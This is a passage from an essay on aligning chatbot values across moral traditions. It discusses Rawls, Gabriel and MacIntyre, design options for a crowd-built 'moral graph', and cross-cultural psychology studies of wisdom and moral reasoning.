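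In an overlapping consensus, unlike a truce, people keep to the principles even if their own side becomes the majority. Rawls's example of a truce is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both sides believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so each would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. The upgrade that divides As and Bs could hardly be part of an overlapping consensus, since its advantage depends on how many raters belong to each group. The upgrade that 60% of each group accepts is a better candidate, but 40% of each group still reject it.

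In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applies Rawls's idea to AI. He argues that even people who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone, so building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who disagree. He therefore looks for principles that people can regard as fair despite their moral disagreements.

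Gabriel's main candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus is human rights. Some people support these rights because they think human life is sacred, others because they see the rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because the rights reduce suffering. Philosophers have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But Gabriel sees a trade-off: rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give guidance in few situations, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Both kinds would rule out a chatbot advising the father to beat his son, but they don't settle whether it should recommend discipline or curiosity.

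Gabriel also considers the ethical codes for AI written by companies, governments and others. One analysis of 84 such documents found that they converge on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but that their writers interpret them quite differently. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus about AI "may be premature". He wants a consensus that people from many cultures have helped to form, that gives concrete guidance, and that people still support once they have seen it in practice. The moral graph gives more concrete guidance than the codes, but so far the only evidence about it comes from Americans who never saw a chatbot following it.

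He borrows another idea from Rawls, the veil of ignorance. People behind the veil choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. A parent who didn't know whether she was an A or a B would take a risk with a chatbot that followed the larger group. She might prefer one that asked what she hoped her son would learn from doing his homework.

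### Liberalism as one more tradition

MacIntyre would reply that Rawls's solution belongs to a tradition too. In chapter 17 of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, he argues that liberals never agreed on the universal principles they were looking for but went on debating them for generations, with their own texts, institutions and heroes. Comment's *Reason Community and the Common Good* quotes him as writing that liberalism "has itself been transformed into a tradition".

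MacIntyre thinks the liberal tradition has its own idea of practical rationality, in which people publicly present their views about the good as preferences, and institutions add these up and weigh them against each other. Someone who says that God forbids abortion may speak, but others will treat her claim as information about what she wants. *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* describes the problem this creates for critics of liberalism, whose conflict with it is mistaken for a conflict within it. The Christian participant in the 2023 trial had the same problem when the chatbot treated her claim about the one true religion as a personal value.

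A procedure that gives everybody one vote and every religion the same kind of card isn't neutral in all its effects. It suits people who already think of their beliefs as their own values, to be respected alongside other people's, better than it suits people who think they have been told the truth and have a duty to pass it on.

A liberal can admit most of this. Rawls said he drew on ideas from the public culture of democratic societies, and he never promised that every way of life would do equally well under liberal institutions. The principles in an overlapping consensus can have a history, as long as people from other traditions find their own reasons to accept them.

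MacIntyre seems to be one of those people. According to Public Discourse (2020), he regards tolerance as integral to rational inquiry, and his defence of liberal political institutions is in some ways more liberal than that of John Locke, who refused to tolerate atheists. A Thomist who thinks that members of a tradition learn by answering objections has a good reason to protect the people who raise them. This reason differs from Locke's, as Rawls would hope.

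The liberal can also ask what the alternative is. As and Bs who live in the same town need shared rules, and any rules must come from somewhere. If MacIntyre objects to counting everyone's vote equally, he should say whose votes should count for more. If he says the As', the Bs are unlikely to accept his answer.

This seems to me a good defence of liberal institutions but a weak one of the moral graph. Rawls wanted citizens to agree about things like courts and elections without having to settle whose way of life is wiser. The moral graph is supposed to settle that question, at least one situation at a time. A father who accepts that Bs may vote and worship as they please hasn't agreed to let them tell him how to raise his son. Because modern states aren't neutral, MacIntyre himself concludes that nobody should generally trust them to promote values. A Thomist might feel the same about a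 chatbot that millions of parents consult.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a broader objection in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They examine three ways of aligning AI: gathering moral judgments from a crowd, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and giving it a written list of principles. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary from MINT, the research group both are affiliated with, they argue that all three fall short where reasonable people disagree about morality. They think a controversial answer needs both enough evidence that it is right and political legitimacy, and that these methods provide neither.

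Their distinction helps to explain why the political reply is tempting, since a developer who can't show that curiosity is wiser can still say that people chose it fairly. If the sample was unfair, the developer can say that the value is wise anyway. Each claim would need its own support. The 500 participants were paid survey volunteers, and nobody had authorised them to decide how a chatbot should advise other people's children. Perhaps that doesn't matter much for a chatbot that a few people use for fun. Gabriel allows that legitimacy may matter less for weaker AI, but he thinks systems that make national or international decisions may need the active endorsement that voting provides.

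### Labels, separate graphs and shared edges

A developer who still wants to build a moral graph could handle the split between As and Bs in several ways, but each requires a moral decision. As *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues, adding up people's judgments cannot avoid deep normative commitments.

The developer could keep one graph and label each edge with the share of each group that accepts it. The label on the edge from discipline to curiosity would show 80% of As and 20% of Bs. A chatbot could then tell the father that people disagree about this, and roughly why. The software could also use the labels to stop PageRank from passing an A's vote to a value that only Bs had endorsed.

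But somebody has to decide who counts as an A, and most raters have picked up their standards from several traditions. Yao and colleagues found that groups of different ages, sexes, regions or ethnicities within a country differed nearly as much as whole countries did (0.306 against 0.354 on their measure). General descriptions of people were also poor guides to particular cases. The researchers used a standard questionnaire about a participant's values to predict which of two values the same person would put first in a concrete situation, and were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A chatbot that learned that a user was a B, and told him what Bs think about homework, might well be wrong about him. Labelling edges by the raters' reasons would avoid some of this, but would require asking for the reasons and sorting them.

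A separate graph for each tradition would go further. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar for cycles, which they take as a sign that a model may have to split into several personalised ones. As could not outvote Bs in a graph built only by Bs. But each tradition would need enough raters to build its own graph. If ten traditions had shared the 1,500 votes of the 2023 trial equally, each would have had one or two votes per edge.

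Giving As and Bs separate graphs would also have moral drawbacks. The eldest daughters who disagree with B's elders would still be outvoted, and no As would be voting with them. Bs would also have less contact with neighbours they might learn from, and MacIntyre thinks that meeting a rival is one of the main ways a tradition discovers its mistakes. An A married to a B would have to choose a graph before asking about their son.

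The developer could instead keep only the edges that a majority of every group accepts. This would remove the upgrade that divides As and Bs and keep the one that doesn't. But it is a form of the "bridging" that Klingefjord and colleagues reject because it favours what people already agree on over what a few have learned. It also leaves very few edges when there are many groups. Suppose 60% of the people in each of ten groups accept an upgrade, and 15 people from each group vote. The chance that a majority of the 15 accept it is about 79% in any one group, but only about 9% in all ten.

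The edges that did survive could be bland. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or "converge on safe abstractions" that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. Requiring every group to agree would encourage the same thing. It also would not filter out agreement that comes from a common culture or a persuasive story. Edges based on that kind of agreement are the most likely to pass, because every group has been exposed to the same influences, such as popular films.

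A mixed design might lose less. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) proposes assessing chatbot answers differently on "consensus" and "pluralism" issues. On consensus issues, an answer has to respect firm legal and moral limits, and on pluralism issues it has to be inclusive, neutral and sensitive to local culture. A moral graph could similarly use shared edges as limits and labelled edges for everything else. This would work well enough for homework, where the father can hear both sides and no life is at stake. It would work less well for abortion, because the Christian participant thought abortion was murder and would not have agreed to treat it as a pluralism issue.

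## Studies of what people in different cultures count as higher, wiser or more reasonable

A developer who keeps only the edges that every group accepts assumes that people from different traditions agree about wisdom often enough to be useful. How much they agree is partly a psychological question, and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. Most of them have asked about ways of reasoning or about wise people, rather than about pairs of values.

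### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), an American psychologist, tried to show that some ways of reasoning about morality are better than others, whoever uses them. According to Snarey and Samuelson's *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (2021), he saw children and adults alike as developing moral philosophers who form their own judgments and can revise them. He began by presenting moral dilemmas to boys from the Chicago area. In the best-known one, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging far more than Heinz can pay for a drug that might save her. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should steal the drug, and scored their reasons, not their yes or no answers.

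Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages. At the first two, a child thinks about punishment or what he can get in return. At the third, a person wants to be a good son or husband in the eyes of people he knows, and at the fourth he wants people to obey the law because society would fall apart otherwise. People at stage 5 judge the law itself by the rights it ought to protect, and people at stage 6 judge it by principles they think everyone should accept. Kohlberg claimed that everybody goes through the stages in the same order, though many stop early, and that each stage is better than the one before.

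Kohlberg interviewed the boys again every few years for two decades, and they hardly ever moved to a lower stage. This looks rather like a transition argument with data. The 2023 trial had no comparable data, since its raters read about imaginary changes in one direction. But we can't tell which changes are improvements from the order in which people make them.

In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. The lower stages appeared nearly everywhere, in the expected order. Stage 5 was rare, and the people who reached it mostly lived in cities and were well educated. It didn't appear in any of the studies of traditional villages. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) had drawn a similar conclusion from studies in Kenya and elsewhere, and added that traditional adults in small face-to-face communities didn't mainly reason at stage 4 either.

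One explanation is that villagers seldom need the higher stages. A farmer settling a boundary quarrel between two families he has known all his life would be foolish to begin with the rights of citizens. Another is that Kohlberg's scoring missed some good reasoning. Snarey gave the example of a village leader in Papua New Guinea who said that if nobody had helped Heinz, the whole community was partly to blame for the theft. This is a serious criticism of how people usually assign blame, but it didn't fit Kohlberg's descriptions of the highest stages.

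The evidence for a shared order is therefore strongest at the bottom of the scale, where traditions hardly disagree. Few people anywhere admire an adult who keeps promises only when he might get caught breaking them. The evidence is weakest at the top, where a Thomist, a Confucian and a liberal would disagree. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* points out that the highest level puts individual principles above law and tradition, which conflicts with the values of more collectivist cultures.

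### Answering as a radical

In 1983 the psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone gave left-wing, moderate and right-wing university students the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages. People who take it read a dilemma, such as Heinz's, then rate and rank a list of ready-made considerations. The left-wing students scored higher than the right-wing ones. A defender of Kohlberg could say that Snarey's villagers hadn't reached the higher stages because they had less schooling than Kohlberg's high scorers, but this is harder to say about university students.

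The students took the test a second time, answering as a radical or a conservative would. When the right-wing students answered as radicals, their scores went up significantly. That shouldn't happen if the test measures how far a person's reasoning has developed, because pretending to be someone else doesn't give people reasoning abilities they lack. Emler and his colleagues concluded that the right-wing students understood the "higher" considerations but didn't share them. In their view, differences in moral reasoning between adults are largely differences in politics.

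In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) repeated the exercise in another political culture. He had 75 politically active students and graduates answer once for themselves and once from a contrasting political position, and he took the results to support Emler's interpretation. *The Development of Political Reasoning* describes a "striking correspondence" between Kohlberg's three upper stages and conservative, liberal and egalitarian attitudes. If the stages rank reasoning from worse to better, they also rank these three ideologies, with conservatism lowest.

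A weakness of the experiment is that the Defining Issues Test requires people only to recognise considerations. A student may be able to guess which sentence a radical would pick without being able to argue for it, so the results don't prove that the conservatives could have reasoned like radicals in an interview. But the results do show that a person's score can rise considerably in an afternoon without the person learning anything, so a "higher" score can't by itself be evidence of greater wisdom.

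### Kohlberg's defence

Kohlberg thought that critics who pointed to other cultures were confusing what people believe with what they are justified in believing. Edwards (1985) makes a similar distinction. Psychologists can find out whether any parts of moral thinking are similar enough to compare across cultures, and if some are, philosophers can ask whether one way of thinking is better. If nobody in a village reasons at stage 5, that is no more evidence against stage 5 than their not knowing trigonometry would be evidence against trigonometry. Kohlberg also denied that the stages measured a person's worth.

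Kohlberg's main reason for calling the later stages better was that people who reach them can settle conflicts they couldn't settle before. Suppose Heinz reasons at stage 3 and wants to be a good husband. The druggist may want to be a good father and leave his children some money. Both men are then trying to live up to their families' expectations, and they can't settle the conflict by reasoning at stage 3. At the highest stage, Heinz asks what he would accept if he didn't know whether he would turn out to be the husband, the druggist or the dying woman, a test Kohlberg called moral musical chairs. A druggist who might turn out to be the dying woman would be unlikely to insist on his price.

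Kohlberg could also cite studies in which people tended to prefer the most advanced reasoning they could understand. This is close to Mill's test, but it compares kinds of reasoning instead of pleasures. Emler's right-wing students are a problem for this argument, at least if they understood the considerations they picked when answering as radicals would, because they had ranked other considerations higher when answering for themselves.

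Other researchers have defended much of Kohlberg's theory. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the available data support the criteria for a strict stage model across cultures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* explains such regularities by saying that people everywhere share some motives and social institutions, and learn from each other by trial and error. *Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* accepts that cultural ideologies contribute to people's moral thinking but still claims that "higher is better" in a philosophical sense.

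In Kohlberg's "moral musical chairs", a person judges a dilemma from the position of each person in it. This is a good argument against the druggist who overcharges for a drug that a dying woman needs, because he would probably be ashamed of his price if he imagined being the patient. But it also requires a person to ignore which of the people involved is his own wife or mother. A Confucian might think that a son who is equally ready to steal for his mother and for a stranger is missing something important. He can follow all of Kohlberg's reasoning and still deny that a wise son would start from impartiality. This kind of impartiality has a long and respectable history in liberal philosophy, from which Kohlberg openly borrowed it, but it isn't a neutral standard.

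The upgrades that raters accepted in the 2023 trial also seemed to lead towards thinking for oneself. The two methods are very different and seem to agree, but their agreement is less impressive because researchers developed both with Americans.

### Rational and reasonable

Psychologists can avoid deciding which reasoning is best by asking ordinary people what they count as good judgment. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) found that people have at least two standards. They asked 239 online workers for three words to describe people who behave rationally and three for people who behave reasonably. The workers described both kinds of people as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but more often called rational people logical or unemotional, and reasonable people kind, honest or fair.

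The same difference showed up in print. In over five billion words of English-language news, 40% of the nouns that most often followed "reasonable" concerned circumstances or other people, compared with 4% for "rational". The researchers found a similar pattern in Spanish and Portuguese books and in Russian texts.

Whether a person was described as reasonable or rational also affected what participants expected that person to do. In a Dictator Game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants in three experiments expected a reasonable person to give between 7% and 20% more than a rational one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In this game, 303 out of 387 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, while only 190 expected a rational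 person to.

Grossmann and his colleagues then repeated the word task and the Dictator Game with about 600 people in Pakistan, including bankers, street merchants and villagers who mostly barter. Overall, these participants also expected reasonable people to give more. The difference was clear among the merchants and villagers, but among the bankers it was too small to rule out chance. More educated participants were less likely to expect a reasonable person to be more generous.

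Two standards of good judgment, rationality and reasonableness, seem to be familiar in several languages and at very different levels of wealth, which is more agreement than MacIntyre's argument would lead one to expect. But people who share both standards can still disagree about which to apply. Participants in these experiments generally wanted a rational person to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side. A landlord and his tenant could agree on what both words mean, and the landlord would still want his own lawyer to be rational and the tenant's to be reasonable.

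A rater who has to say whether somebody became "wiser" might take it to mean more rational or more reasonable. *The reasonable, the rational, and the good* proposes that people connect rational judgment with well-defined problems. Raters could then use the rational standard for a problem like a tax return, but this wouldn't help them much in choosing a standard for a problem like a boy who won't do his homework.

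### Who seems wise

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked about wisdom directly. Their participants were about 2,700 people in 16 groups, from Canadian students to Meitei speakers in India and Zulu speakers in South Africa. Participants each compared ten people, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and themselves. For each pair, they imagined both people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer and answered 19 questions, such as which of the two would be more likely to think logically or to care about others' feelings. They then rated how wise each person was.

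The researchers didn't find the large cultural differences they expected. In all eight regions, the answers fell into two groups. One, which they call reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and using past experience. The other, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. People rated as wisest those who seemed strong on both.

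Wisdom ratings correlated more strongly with reflection (0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (0.23). Between two people who seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as slightly *less* wise, unless both were very reflective. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they thought the two were about equally reflective and the teacher was more caring. This pattern was statistically significant in five regions but not in North America, South America or Morocco, so people in different regions may weigh the two qualities a little differently.

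People in different regions also agreed less about how socio-emotionally aware the ten people were than about how reflective they were. The average correlation between regions' placements was 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness and 0.97 for reflection. The researchers suggest that local customs may influence what counts as caring behaviour more than what counts as thinking logically.

This is probably the best evidence so far that people in very different places recognise a wise person by similar signs. But the researchers chose the signs in advance, mostly from existing psychological work on wisdom. They say that asking about more specific behaviours, such as praying, might have produced further dimensions, and that the questionnaire format may have made the answers more alike. The groups were also convenience samples, and those from the Americas were university students, who may have learned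 similar ideas about wisdom from similar courses.

For the item closest to religion, participants judged who would pay attention to what nature or divinity was telling them. How closely this went with socio-emotional awareness varied between regions, and the Meitei, Zulu and Sepedi speakers stood out. The researchers tentatively suggest that more traditional communities put more emphasis on nature and divinity. The Christian participant in the 2023 trial would have wanted this item near the top of the list.

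### A feeling about a job applicant

People may agree on the qualities of a wise person but disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. In *Which should you use, intuition or logic?*, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) tested one such conflict. In their first study, 76 American and 58 Korean undergraduates ranked ten traits by how much they matter for success at work and with family and friends. The Koreans ranked "intuitive" above "logical", with average ranks of 6.2 and 7.1 (1 being the most important). The Americans ranked "logical" slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

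In the second study, 80 students at a Canadian university, 47 of European background and 33 who spoke Chinese or Korean at home, read a story about a hiring decision and rated the person who made it. In the story, J. has to choose between two applicants for a job at a bank, and company rules require him to go by experience, references and test results. B. is the better candidate by those criteria, but during the interview J. had a feeling that A. would be better for the job. In one version J. follows his feeling and hires A., and in the other he follows the rule and hires B. Each student read only one version, and some read a similar story about a law firm instead.

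The East Asian Canadians rated the person who followed the feeling as wiser and more competent than the one who followed the rule. The European Canadians showed no reliable preference. So two groups at the same university, who had lived in Canada for about 15 years on average, judged the same decision by somewhat different standards of wisdom.

The samples were very small, with only about 16 East Asian Canadians reading each version, and the difference in wisdom ratings was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Buchtel and Norenzayan also point out that averages hide disagreements within each group. The result is too uncertain to rely on until it is repeated with more people. It doesn't contradict the agreement that Rudnev and colleagues found, though, because readers can think a wise person is both logical and perceptive and still have to choose which matters more when they judge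 the bank story.

### Thinking it over alone

The largest of these studies had people choose the wisest way of making a decision. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, surveyed 3,517 adults in 12 countries and 13 languages, including 118 people from two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, whom they interviewed in person. Participants read short dilemmas developed with anthropologists to make sense locally. In one, Carlos asks his neighbour Marcos to help prepare his field before the rains. If Marcos helps, he won't finish his own work in time and will have a smaller harvest.

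Marcos could follow his gut feeling, think it through by himself, take his friends' advice, or ask many strangers and do what most of them suggest. Participants said which of these they would do, which was the wisest, and which most people from their culture would choose. In every society, people most often preferred to decide alone, either by gut feeling or by thinking it through, and they also considered these the wisest options. They were less sure that others in their culture would decide alone, and expected them to take friends' advice about as often.

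The preference for deciding alone was weaker where people think of themselves mainly through their relationships, but it didn't reverse. Co-author Edouard Machery told Pittwire (2025), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that the research teams were most surprised by how little preferences varied between cultures.

This result counts somewhat against the view that only modern Westerners prize independent judgment. But the main finding combines gut feeling and careful thought, so it doesn't bear on the disagreement between Buchtel and Norenzayan's two groups. The list of options also left out the sources of advice that people in many traditions trust most. Marcos could ask his friends or a crowd of strangers, but he couldn't ask a priest, a grandmother or an elder, or look in a sacred text. A devout participant who thinks his friends are no better informed than he is might have chosen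 to think it over alone because asking an imam wasn't an option.

Participants may also call a strategy wise partly because it is their own, so the researchers expected the two answers to correlate.

### Wise people and wiser values

Even if everyone in the study had agreed that Marcos should think the matter over by himself, they could still have disagreed about whether he should help Carlos. One person might think a wise man puts a neighbour's need before a slightly bigger harvest, and another might think a wise man feeds his own children first. Grossmann and colleagues wanted to know how people think Marcos should decide, so they had no reason to ask what he should value most.

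People can agree about who is wise and still disagree about which values are wiser. Nine judges may agree that a good judge is learned, patient and fair, and regard each other as good judges, but still split five to four on a case. The signs of wisdom that Rudnev and colleagues found are thin in Walzer's sense, since people from many traditions can recognise them without agreeing on much else. The father who wants his son to do dull homework and the mother who wants to awaken the boy's curiosity could both think before they act, control their tempers and care about the boy's feelings, so they might be equally wise by these signs.

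A moral graph could use the signs of wisdom to compare two values when only one includes them. For example, people in most countries would probably think it wiser for a chatbot to find out how the other person sees a quarrel than to take the user's side at once. This may cover a fair number of everyday cases, but Buchtel and Norenzayan's bank story suggests that people agree less when each side has one of the signs.

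Most of these studies compare countries, regions or language groups rather than moral traditions. A lecture hall in Seoul may contain Catholics, Buddhists and atheists, so two countries can have the same average while the traditions within each disagree sharply. *Moral Development in Culture* (2005) describes how anthropologists and psychologists came to object to calling whole continents individualist or collectivist, because people everywhere care about both independence and their ties to others.

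As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study in which members of different moral traditions judge the same value upgrade. Buchtel and Norenzayan's design would be a good model. Half of the readers in each tradition would get a story about giving up discipline for curiosity, and the other half the reverse. The researchers would recruit people through churches, mosques and temples as well as universities, and ask for their reasons.

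Such a study would need far more people than the bank story had. To reliably detect a difference between 80% of one tradition accepting a move and 60% of another, researchers need about 80 readers from each tradition. With two traditions and two directions, each pair of values requires 320 answers. Testing all 100 edges of the American graph would take 32,000 answers, more than twenty times as many as the 2023 trial could have collected. A developer could test the ten most disputed edges with 3,200.
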